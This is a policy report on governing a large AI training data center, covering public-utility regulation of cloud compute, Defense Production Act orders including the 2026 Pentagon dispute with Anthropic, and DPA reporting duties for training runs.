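Congress could probably make the example campus a public utility, but no agency has the power to do so now. Under these proposals, the cloud company would have to get a license, publish its prices and sell computing to any customer, the way a power company sells electricity. A regulator would know far more about the campus than the government does today, and could decide whether the company may expand it. Security would improve much less than oversight, and the duty to serve any customer could make it worse.

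### Businesses "affected with a public interest"

In 1871 Illinois passed a law on grain warehouses in cities of at least 100,000 people, which in practice meant Chicago. Owners needed a license and had to post a $10,000 bond. They had to publish their rates every January, charge everyone the same, and charge no more than two cents a bushel for the first 30 days of storage. The state constitution also required weekly sworn statements of the grain in store and let customers inspect the books. Munn & Scott, which ran one of the warehouses, had no license and charged more than the limit, and a court fined it $100.

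The firm appealed, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. The Court relied on an old English doctrine about ferries and wharves, under which private property becomes "affected with a public interest" when its use affects the whole community. The owner must then accept public control, but can end that control by stopping the use.

For decades afterwards, judges decided which businesses qualified. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that how far a business can be regulated depends on its nature, its relation to the public and the abuses to be feared. In a 1927 case about the resale of theater tickets, the Court added that a legislature can't make price controls lawful just by declaring that a business qualifies. In 1932 it struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to sell ice.

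The Supreme Court ended the restrictive period in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). New York had set a minimum price of nine cents for a quart of milk, and Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, was convicted of selling two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, the minimum price of the milk alone. The Court upheld his conviction, holding that there is no closed class of businesses affected with a public interest and that states may also regulate prices outside utilities and monopolies. A price law fails only if it is arbitrary, discriminatory or clearly irrelevant to a legitimate goal.

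Congress could regulate the price of computing without proving that anyone has a monopoly on it, but the Constitution forbids rates so low that they amount to confiscation. Since Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas (1944), courts have asked whether investors can earn a return comparable to that of businesses with similar risks.

### What a utility has to do

Legislatures have chosen different tools for different industries, so there is no single set of utility rules. These are the usual ones:

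| Tool | At a power company | At the example campus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate before building | A commission decides whether the public needs a new plant | The cloud company shows the need for the campus and for each expansion |
| Duty to serve | Anyone in the area who pays can have power | Anyone who pays can rent accelerators |
| Non-discrimination | Similar customers get similar terms | A small lab gets the same terms as a large one for the same service |
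| Filed rates | The company may charge only the prices on public file | The price of an accelerator-hour is public |
| Open books | The company keeps standard accounts, which the regulator audits | The regulator sees costs, equipment and contracts |
| Limits on affiliates | The company can't favor or overpay a sister company | The cloud company can't favor its own AI models |

The Illinois law already had several of these tools, but its license did not require showing that Chicago needed another warehouse. Modern certificates add that requirement, which gives the regulator control over how much a company builds.

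### What happened when regulators tried this on the internet

A common carrier is a business legally required to serve everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The FCC has spent more than a decade arguing in court over whether internet providers are common carriers.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 separates "telecommunications services", which carry a customer's data unchanged, from "information services", which store or process it. Only telecommunications services come with common-carrier duties. In 2014 a federal appeals court threw out most of the FCC's rules against blocking or slowing websites, because the FCC was treating broadband providers as common carriers while classifying their service as an information service. The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, and the same court upheld that decision in 2016. A new Republican majority at the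 FCC reversed the reclassification in 2017, and the court largely upheld that too. In 2024 a Democratic majority restored the rules.

In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which had treated internet providers as common carriers. The Supreme Court had ruled the previous summer that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the appeals court interpreted the Communications Act itself and found that internet access is an information service. Cloud computing fits that category even more clearly, because data centers are built to process data, while internet access mostly moves it. The FCC therefore could not make a cloud company a common carrier by reinterpreting the Act.

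States have somewhat more freedom. In 2024 a federal appeals court let New York require internet providers to offer low-income households a plan for about $15 a month. A state could try something similar with computing, but AI companies could easily avoid its rules by training their models in another state, whereas home internet has to be provided where the customer lives.

Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large social media companies moderate posts, partly on the theory that these companies resemble common carriers. One appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, saying that a state can't remove a company's free speech rights by labeling it a common carrier. Another upheld the Texas law. In 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both decisions for further review, but its majority opinion treated the selection of posts for a feed as protected speech. Renting out processors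 involves very little expression, so a duty to serve imposed on data centers would probably face fewer free speech objections than a rule on what a chatbot may refuse to say.

### The case for treating compute as a utility

The idea dates to at least 1961, when the computer scientist John McCarthy said that computing might someday be organized as a public utility like the telephone system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water", though he probably was not proposing that a government commission set OpenAI's prices.

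Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the fullest legal argument in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a few companies dominate the first three. At the time, Nvidia reportedly had 80 to 95% of the market for AI graphics chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google led the cloud market.

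Narechania and Sitaraman argue that cloud customers have trouble leaving their providers. Switching can mean rewriting software and paying fees to take data out, and some businesses have said that even a 20% discount would not make them switch. A provider that also sells AI models can take advantage of this to favor its own products. Because lawsuits may come too late, Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that shape the market in advance.

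Their strongest proposal is to separate cloud computing from the layers above it. They compare this to a 1906 law that stopped railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. A regulator can easily see whether a company owns a forbidden line of business, but checking that it treats its rivals fairly takes constant monitoring. Under such a rule, Google could not both rent out computers and develop models. The cloud company at the example campus has no models of its own, so it would not have to change anything.

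*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) adds that utilities were historically identified by their resemblance to one another rather than by a strict definition. They tend to be services that other businesses depend on, in markets where something limits competition. Cloud computing fits this description fairly well. The test doesn't exclude much, though, since it also covers blacksmiths, whom some jurisdictions once regulated as utilities.

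Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, introduced a bill in early October 2026 that would require every AI company to hold a public charter (Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026)). The charter is more like a license for the company than a certificate for a site. Jayapal's article in The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), opens with a 19-year-old who died after asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs, so her concern is more with harm to users than with the security of data centers.

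### Is compute a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q, then C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2) however the output is split. Local power lines are the usual example, because a second set on the same street would cost about as much as the first but wouldn't increase demand for electricity.

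Unlike power grids, AI training sites are not natural monopolies. If demand for computing doubles, someone has to build a second campus, which costs about $40 billion whether the existing cloud company or a competitor builds it. A large company can negotiate lower chip prices, but that saving is small compared with the cost of a duplicate power grid.

New companies have also entered the market. SpaceXAI and Oracle, which were not among the three cloud companies that led the market in 2024, now run two of the three largest AI data centers. But only companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars can enter at this scale, and five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. This looks like an oligopoly, which may justify some rules but doesn't make competition wasteful.

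At first sight, the natural-monopoly claim is more plausible for models. Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) pointed out that a model is expensive to train but cheap to run, so the average cost of an answer keeps falling as a company gains customers. More customers also provide more data for improving the model.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree. They argue that a company can match the best model cheaply if it is willing to be about six months late. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and in late 2024 DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for its best public model in January 2025 and $1.25 for a better one that August. They also argue that data from a large user base matters less now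 that models improve mainly by practicing on problems with checkable answers.

Goldstein and Salib are probably right that models are not a natural monopoly. In late 2026, three companies were still competing for the lead, and the best downloadable models were some months behind. But Goldstein and Salib understate the fixed costs. In their example, training costs $1 billion and answering users costs $5 billion, while in 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers. Much of that research is a fixed cost, and the final training run is only part of it.

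Their essay is also about models and sets aside the market for computing. They accept that chips and cloud services look substantially more concentrated than models, and say they don't know how those markets will develop. So they don't answer the case for regulating the example campus.

Their objection to the remedy applies more widely. They argue that utility regulation suits an industry with a stable product, because the regulator has to decide what the company should build and how good it must be. Experts disagree deeply about how AI will develop, they say, and the way to find out is to let many companies make expensive bets. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) similarly calls fears of monopoly in generative AI overstated and warns that acting early could harm innovation. In reply, Narechania and Sitaraman say that the industry's basic structure is stable even though the models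 change, and that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves.

McNish (2026) thinks economists have defined natural monopoly so narrowly that nothing real meets the definition, and proposes a five-part test instead. The definition matters less in law than in economics, because *Nebbia* lets a legislature regulate prices whether or not an industry counts as a natural monopoly. Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Even Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, which supports the idea, notes that nobody has successfully applied utility law to a new industry in decades.

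### What would a regulated price look like?

Regulators usually start from the revenue a utility needs in a year:

revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (rate of return × rate base)

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. The rate base is the part of the investment that customers have not yet paid off. Suppose the regulator assumes that the chips at the example campus last 5 years and the buildings 20, and allows a 9% return:

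| Item | Calculation | First year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating cost | Assumed, including electricity | $1.5 billion |
| Depreciation of chips and servers | $30 billion ÷ 5 | $6.0 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings | $10 billion ÷ 20 | $0.5 billion |
| Return on capital | 9% × $40 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Total | | $11.6 billion |

The price would be about $2.65 per accelerator-hour if all 500,000 accelerators ran all year, and it would have to double if half of them were idle.

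Depreciation makes up 56% of the total. If the whole $40 billion lasted 40 years, as a power plant might, depreciation would be $1 billion a year and the first-year total would be $6.1 billion. Power companies and their regulators often argue about the rate of return, but changing it by one percentage point would change the total here by only $0.4 billion, while chips lasting three years instead of five would add $4 billion. The hardest question in a rate case would therefore be how long a chip stays useful, and the cloud company would know much more about that than the regulator.

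The bill would fall to about $9.3 billion in the fifth year as customers paid off the equipment, then rise again when the cloud company bought new chips. By then, a competitor's newer chips might do the same work for half the price. Unlike most power customers, an AI company could switch providers, and the cloud company might never recover its costs. The regulator would have to keep competitors out, which is hard to defend without a natural monopoly, or allow a return well above 9% to compensate investors for the risk.

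Rate regulation can also encourage overbuilding. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a utility whose allowed return exceeds its cost of capital has a reason to overinvest. At the campus, this would mean buying more chips. Only a regulator willing to refuse certificates could restrain that, and it would need its own forecast of how much computing the country needs.

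### What it would do for safety

Utility law would be most useful for finding out what compute exists. To get a certificate, a cloud company would have to describe the site before construction, when changes are cheapest. The regulator could later inspect the company's books to see which chips it bought and which customers it served. It could also refuse an expansion or approve it in stages. People who think AI is developing too fast might welcome the delays that worry Goldstein and Salib.

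Rates could help pay for security that the AI company has no commercial reason to buy. A regulator could approve an extra $500 million a year for security and let the cloud company add it to the price, which would raise the first-year bill by about 4%. Someone would still have to decide what security to buy. Utility commissions are good at examining costs, but a separate body sets the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards.

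The duty to serve causes the most trouble. A cloud company can now turn away a customer because something seems wrong, but a common carrier generally needs a reason that the law accepts. In 2009 the federal railroad regulator told Union Pacific that it had to quote prices for hauling chlorine, which can kill people if a tank car leaks, over long distances to places with closer suppliers.

Carriers of dangerous goods rely on safety rules that apply to every shipment, and Congress could set similar rules for computing. It could require identity checks and a review of very large training runs, and oblige cloud companies to serve anyone who passed. The government would then decide who gets service, which companies now decide privately, and a front company with good paperwork might pass.

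Equal access could also weaken the protection of weights directly. The campus has one tenant, so its network can be closed to everyone else. If the cloud company had to divide the machines among several AI companies, each would share a building and perhaps a maintenance network with its competitors. A strict rule separating cloud computing from models would have a similar drawback. A company that trains on its own hardware can guard its weights from end to end, but the rule would require every AI company to keep them on someone else's machines. Public filings might also help an attacker decide which site to target.

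Some supporters want utility regulation because of the dangers AI models may pose. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. But rate commissions have no particular skill in testing for such abilities, and setting fair prices wouldn't make the models safer.

If an intruder copied a customer's model weights through the maintenance network, the usual utility rules would not have required the cloud company to separate that network beforehand. The regulator could investigate afterwards and, if the company had been careless, refuse to let it charge customers for the cleanup. That penalty would apply only to the cloud company's own costs, because the weights belong to the customer and are not in the rate base.

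## What could the government order under the Defense Production Act?

The president could probably make the cloud company at the example campus rent the government a tenth of the machines, ahead of the AI company that already uses them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president that kind of power over private contracts. Forcing an AI company to sell its model on new terms, or to retrain it, would be much harder to defend in court. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026. None of these orders would impose a lasting security duty on the campus. The Act's main powers expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews them again.

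### How a rated order works

Title I of the Act lets the president put contracts that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of all others. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the Act's workhorse and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services.

A contract or order given priority under the Defense Production Act is called a rated order. The president has divided the power to prioritize orders among several departments by executive order. Commerce covers most industrial goods and services, and it has authorized other agencies, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, to place rated orders under its rules. The Defense Department places roughly 300,000 a year.

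A valid rated order carries a DO or DX rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the supplier must follow Commerce's regulation. DX orders, for the most urgent programs, go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated ones. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the limit can be as short as six hours.

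The supplier normally has to accept, even if other customers must wait. If it can't deliver by the date in the order, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse in a few other cases, unless Commerce directs otherwise:

- **Terms:** the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- **Wrong supplier:** the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".
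- **Own use:** the supplier makes the item or performs the service only for itself and has sold none of it in the past two years.

A company that trains models on its own hardware and rents none of it out could therefore refuse an order for computing time, but the cloud company at the example campus could not, because it sells computing time.

A supplier that accepts a rated order must put the same rating on what it buys to fill that order, and its own suppliers must do the same, though small purchases are mostly exempt. A rated order for computing time could therefore reach a company that makes replacement network switches and has never dealt with the government.

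The maximum penalty for willfully breaking these rules is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company with $30 billion of chips, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

Section 707 protects companies from liability for damages that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It also forbids suppliers from charging higher prices or setting different terms for rated orders than for other comparable orders.

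### Allocations

Title I also lets the president require any capable company to accept a contract. The president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he or she thinks necessary. Under Commerce's rules, an allocation can be a set-aside, which requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders. It can also be a directive to do or stop doing something, or a cap on how much of a resource anyone may use for a given purpose.

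During the Korean War, the government used allocations to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that officials have barely used the power since. Commerce's rules reserve allocations for shortages that rated orders can't solve, and call for officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers.

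The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would badly disrupt civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market, not for an ordinary rated order.

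### Are computing time and models covered?

Computing time fits the statute's definitions well. The U.S. Code defines "facilities" as all types of buildings, other than farms, places of worship and private homes, and includes services relating to a building's use. A data center is plainly a facility, and renting out its machines is arguably such a service. "Services" is defined separately to cover any effort needed for or incidental to a long list of activities, ending with "other national defense programs and activities". Computing time for a military program easily falls within that definition.

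Whether the government could order a trained model is less clear, and depends on what it asks for. Access to a model over the internet is a service. A copy of the weights would have to count as a "material", which the U.S. Code defines to include products, items of supply and technical information ancillary to using them. Weights are a product in the everyday sense, so the definition probably covers them. But most leading AI companies sell answers and keep the weights, so they could argue that a copy of the weights is an item they don't supply.

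A modified model doesn't exist when the order arrives, so the government would have to order the work of making it. The definition of services helps, because it includes the "development" of a "critical technology item", and the president decides which technologies are critical. But the definition only establishes that retraining is the sort of work Title I can cover, not that the president can make a company do work it has never offered to anyone.

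The Act also defines "national defense" to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. If officials treat the example campus as critical infrastructure, they could rate an order for its benefit even though nobody there does military work.

### Loans and purchases

Title III does not let the government compel anyone. It lets the president, or an agency the president chooses, offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand the supply of something essential to defense. The statute lists "providers of critical infrastructure" among the eligible borrowers, so a critical infrastructure label would help somewhat here.

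The normal spending limits are low by AI standards. According to the Congressional Research Service, purchases and subsidies for any one shortfall need an act of Congress once they exceed $50 million, one eight-hundredth of the cost of the example campus. The fund behind Title III can carry over at most $750 million of uncommitted money from one year to the next. The president can waive many of the conditions in a national emergency. Funding is also growing. Congress provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act's programs between fiscal years 2020 and 2026, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone.

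A subsidy, like a regulated price, could pay for extra security, such as tamper-resistant hardware or a separate maintenance network. The subsidy agreement could require the cloud company to keep the equipment in use. That requirement would be the closest thing in the Act to a security standard, but it would apply only to companies that took the money. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, finds that the Act has filled gaps in emergencies but has had mixed results in strengthening the defense industrial base for the long term.

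### Voluntary agreements

Section 708 lets competitors cooperate without breaking antitrust law if the government organizes the cooperation. The president or a delegate must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". A federal agency then sponsors the agreement, holds the meetings and keeps records. The attorney general must find, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years before it needs renewal.

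Companies that join a voluntary agreement under the Act have a defense against antitrust and breach-of-contract suits if they prove that they followed the agreement. Shipping companies have long had such agreements to carry military cargo in wartime, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up in 2020 for pandemic medical supplies.

Section 708 may be the most useful part of the Act for AI companies. They could agree on common background checks for data center technicians, for example, or jointly refuse to rent from any cloud company that didn't meet a shared security standard. A joint refusal could otherwise look like an illegal boycott under antitrust law. Section 708 is also permanent, so it would survive a lapse of the 2015 information-sharing law, which expires on the same day as the Act's main powers. But the process is slow, it needs the president's support, and no company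 has to join or stay.

### When the powers run out

Congress passed the Act in 1950 with an expiry date and has renewed it at least 53 times. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and another in October and November 2025. Congress has since extended the Act three times, to January 30, September 30 and December 11, 2026.

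The latest extension is in the stopgap funding law, whose text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiration date from September to December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 and became law in early September, so there was no gap this time.

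Four sections never expire:

| Section of Title 50 | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| 4514 | Bars wage and price controls under the Act unless Congress approves them |
| 4557 | Protects companies that comply with orders (section 707) |
| 4558 | Allows voluntary agreements (section 708) |
| 4565 | Gives CFIUS its power to review foreign investments |

If the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. So if the Pentagon signed a rated contract for computing time at the campus on December 10 and the Act lapsed the next day, the cloud company would probably still have to honor it. Even during a lapse, the older Selective Service Act lets the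 president place compulsory orders for goods for the armed forces.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could use priorities only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This requirement is less strict than it sounds, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are in force at any time. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion in mid-August. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill, would also limit controls on the civilian distribution of a material to one year, extendable by up to 180 days.

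### How the government used the Act in 2026

Most of the year's uses of the Act involved funding for energy. In April, President Trump determined that several kinds of energy supply, including natural gas pipelines and processing, were essential to national defense, which made them eligible for Title III funding.

In a June 11 memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported that the war with Iran had depleted stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles. The finding uses the wording of section 708, so its main legal effect was probably to let munitions makers negotiate voluntary agreements, although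 headlines saying Trump had invoked the Act suggest compulsion.

In September, Trump changed the delegations so that the Interior and Energy departments could each use certain energy powers under the Act on its own, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

On October 8, Trump announced up to $150 million of Title III money for petroleum production, storage and logistics at refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). An October 22 memorandum authorized the Pentagon to use purchases and other financial tools to expand petroleum capacity, but named no projects (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026).

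The October money has drawn criticism for how the administration chose the recipients. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest award would help a pipeline carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. That is a fair description of the trend, and an administration that can call a refinery essential to national defense could easily say the same of an AI training campus.

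### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said the government might use the Act to compel Anthropic if it refused. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using the company's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.

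The deadline passed without a Title I order. The Pentagon instead labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its technology was essential. No court ruled on the threat, so the legal question is still open. Rozenshtein argues that the answer depends on what the government demands.

**Priority access.** The government's legal case is strong if it only wants to be served first. Anthropic already sells access to Claude, so a rated order would put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for the same service. This would not have settled the February dispute, because the Pentagon was asking for different terms rather than faster service.

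The government might demand the same model under contract terms that remove the limits on its use. The Pentagon could argue that the product is unchanged, since the weights and abilities stay the same. If Anthropic cited its right to refuse buyers who reject its regular terms, Commerce could direct it to accept the order anyway. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which the president may use on any conditions the president considers necessary.

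Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no one an unrestricted Claude. Section 707 offers some support. It bars a supplier from imposing worse terms on a rated order than on comparable orders, which most naturally means that the supplier may impose the same terms. That argument would be weaker if Anthropic had waived its limits for another customer.

Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein suggests that the breadth of the allocation power favors the government. That may overstate the government's case, because allocation is meant for sharing out scarce goods, and in February the Pentagon could buy as much Claude as it wanted. It also had alternatives, since other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work and xAI had accepted them for classified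 work. However, judges rarely second-guess a president about what national defense requires.

The government's case is weakest if it demands a version of Claude retrained without its safety training. A retrained model looks like a new product, and agencies and scholars disagree about whether Title I can force a company to make one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. Baker replies that if Congress had meant to allow this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

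The major questions doctrine supports Baker. Courts applying it want clear authorization from Congress before accepting a claim of vast executive power, and the Supreme Court recently relied on it in striking down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best reply is that the Act is explicitly a law for directing private industry, so Congress has clearly authorized some compulsion. That argument is strong for priority access but weakens as demands move further from products a company already sells.

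The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones under the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The Defense Production Act does grant a power to compel, so the government would start from a better position than it had against Apple.

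Anthropic could also object on free speech grounds. If deciding how a model should behave is an editorial choice, an order to retrain it would force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on social media feeds, *Moody v. NetChoice*, partly supports this argument, but several justices doubted how far the ruling's protection goes. The government could answer that it was buying a tool for its own use, and that nobody would mistake what a model told a military analyst for Anthropic's own opinion. The objection would be much weaker against an order that changed only the contract terms, because the model would stay the same.

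Because refusing risks criminal penalties, a company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it might get within days. But most disputes may never reach a judge. As Baker points out, officials can sometimes get what they want without using the power, because they might have it.

### Three orders at the example campus

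Anthropic's dispute was about a model, which belongs to the tenant. Orders about the campus would mostly go to the cloud company or its suppliers.

**The government could reserve a tenth of the campus's capacity, or 50,000 accelerators.** This would cost about $1.2 billion a year at the regulated-utility price worked out above, about $2.65 per accelerator-hour. If the Pentagon had a job ready to run, it could place a rated order with the cloud company. If it only wanted the machines kept available, it would need a set-aside, a type of allocation, with which the government has much less experience.

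The cloud company would have few grounds to refuse the rated order. It sells this service, and its lease with the AI company would not excuse it, because a rated order comes before an unrated one. The AI company would lose a tenth of its machines, and section 707 would bar it from recovering damages from the cloud company. Its training would slow by about a tenth, or by more if engineers had to pause a run to rearrange it.

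As under a duty to serve, the AI company would have to share the site, but with government staff or contractors. A rated order doesn't require separate networks for the two users, so the companies would have to negotiate that quickly.

**Displacing the tenant.** A rated order for all 500,000 accelerators would be the same kind of order on a larger scale, but much easier to challenge. It would cost about $11.6 billion a year at the same price, and Title I provides no funding, so Congress would probably have to. As an allocation, it would conflict with Commerce's policy of spreading the burden, because one AI company would bear all of it. If the aim was to stop the tenant from training, the order would be even harder to defend, since Title I exists to get goods and services to the government.

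The government also could not simply take over the campus. The original Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The Selective Service Act still allows the president to seize a plant that refuses a compulsory military order, but it covers "articles or materials", and computing time is hard to describe as either.

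The displaced AI company might seek compensation from the government, and older Supreme Court decisions support either outcome. In 1923 the Court denied compensation to a company whose contract to buy steel became worthless when the government took the mill's entire output. In 1931 it ordered compensation for a paper mill that had lost its leased right to draw canal water at Niagara Falls. The AI company would have a stronger claim if its lease gave it rights to particular machines than if it had bought a quantity of computing.

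The order would not give the government the model, because the AI company would copy the model's weights to another site and erase them from the campus. But a hurried move of that size would make the weights easier to steal.

If an attack destroyed the campus's main transformers and the manufacturer had a long waiting list, an agency could authorize a priority rating for the replacements, which would require the manufacturer to build them ahead of unrated orders. The legal basis would be the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The Act has a separate power for projects that increase domestic energy supplies, but it fits badly because the campus only consumes energy.

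This order is probably the most useful and least controversial of the three, but each transformer that goes to the campus early arrives late at another site, which might be a hospital or a town. The United States also imports most of its large transformers, and foreign factories don't have to obey an American priority rating. Title III could help build more factories at home, and President Biden declared transformers essential to national defense for that purpose in 2022, but a new factory takes years to build.

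| Order | Who receives it | Legal footing | Security duty afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve a tenth | Cloud company | Strong for a rated order, less tested for a set-aside | Only what the contract says, while it runs |
| Displace the tenant | Cloud company | Doubtful | None; the weights move elsewhere |
| Speed up a transformer | Manufacturer | Fairly strong, but only for US factories | None |

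None of these orders would create a lasting duty to protect the campus, because a supplier's obligation under a rated order ends at delivery. The closest Title I comes is letting the president allocate goods "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. In a chip shortage, an official might try to allocate new accelerators only to sites that met a security standard. That would be a bold use of a power that officials have barely exercised since the 1950s. It would require a real shortage, would not cover the 500,000 accelerators already on the campus, and would probably end when Title I next lapsed.

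## Can the Defense Production Act require reports on training runs?

The Defense Production Act probably lets the government require an AI company to report a large training run, but not to protect the model. President Biden used the Act to demand such reports in October 2023, and the Commerce Department proposed making the requirement permanent the next year. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. No court ruled on whether the reporting requirement was lawful. Nobody at the example campus currently has to file such a report with the federal government.

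### What section 705 allows

The power to require reports comes from section 705, which is separate from the Title I power to put government orders first. Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means. The president can require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes studies of whether US industry can support national defense.

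Officials can require reports under the Act only after defining the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Willfully withholding a required report is also a crime, with the same maximum penalties as defying a rated order. H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Act, would raise the fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

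If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials can't disclose what it sent unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defense. An official who willfully leaks the information faces the same penalties as a company that withholds it.

Section 705 is due to expire with the Act's main powers on December 11 because it isn't one of the permanent sections. But its own text extends the power to obtain information for two years after the Act lapses. A company subpoenaed during a lapse could dispute which provision controls.

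Commerce mostly uses section 705 to survey industries that supply the military. In November 2026 it joined the Pentagon in surveying about 500 manufacturers to learn why qualifying 3D-printed parts for military use costs so much and takes so long, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). Most of these surveys cover topics such as employment, suppliers, finances and research, and lead to a single long assessment. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, notes that BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, assessed the AI industry this way once before, in 1994.

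### The 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 told the commerce secretary to collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. The companies had to report on:

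- **Training:** what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and cyber measures that protected them.
- **Tests:** the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The example campus would have had to give the government this information, which no federal agency is now entitled to request routinely.

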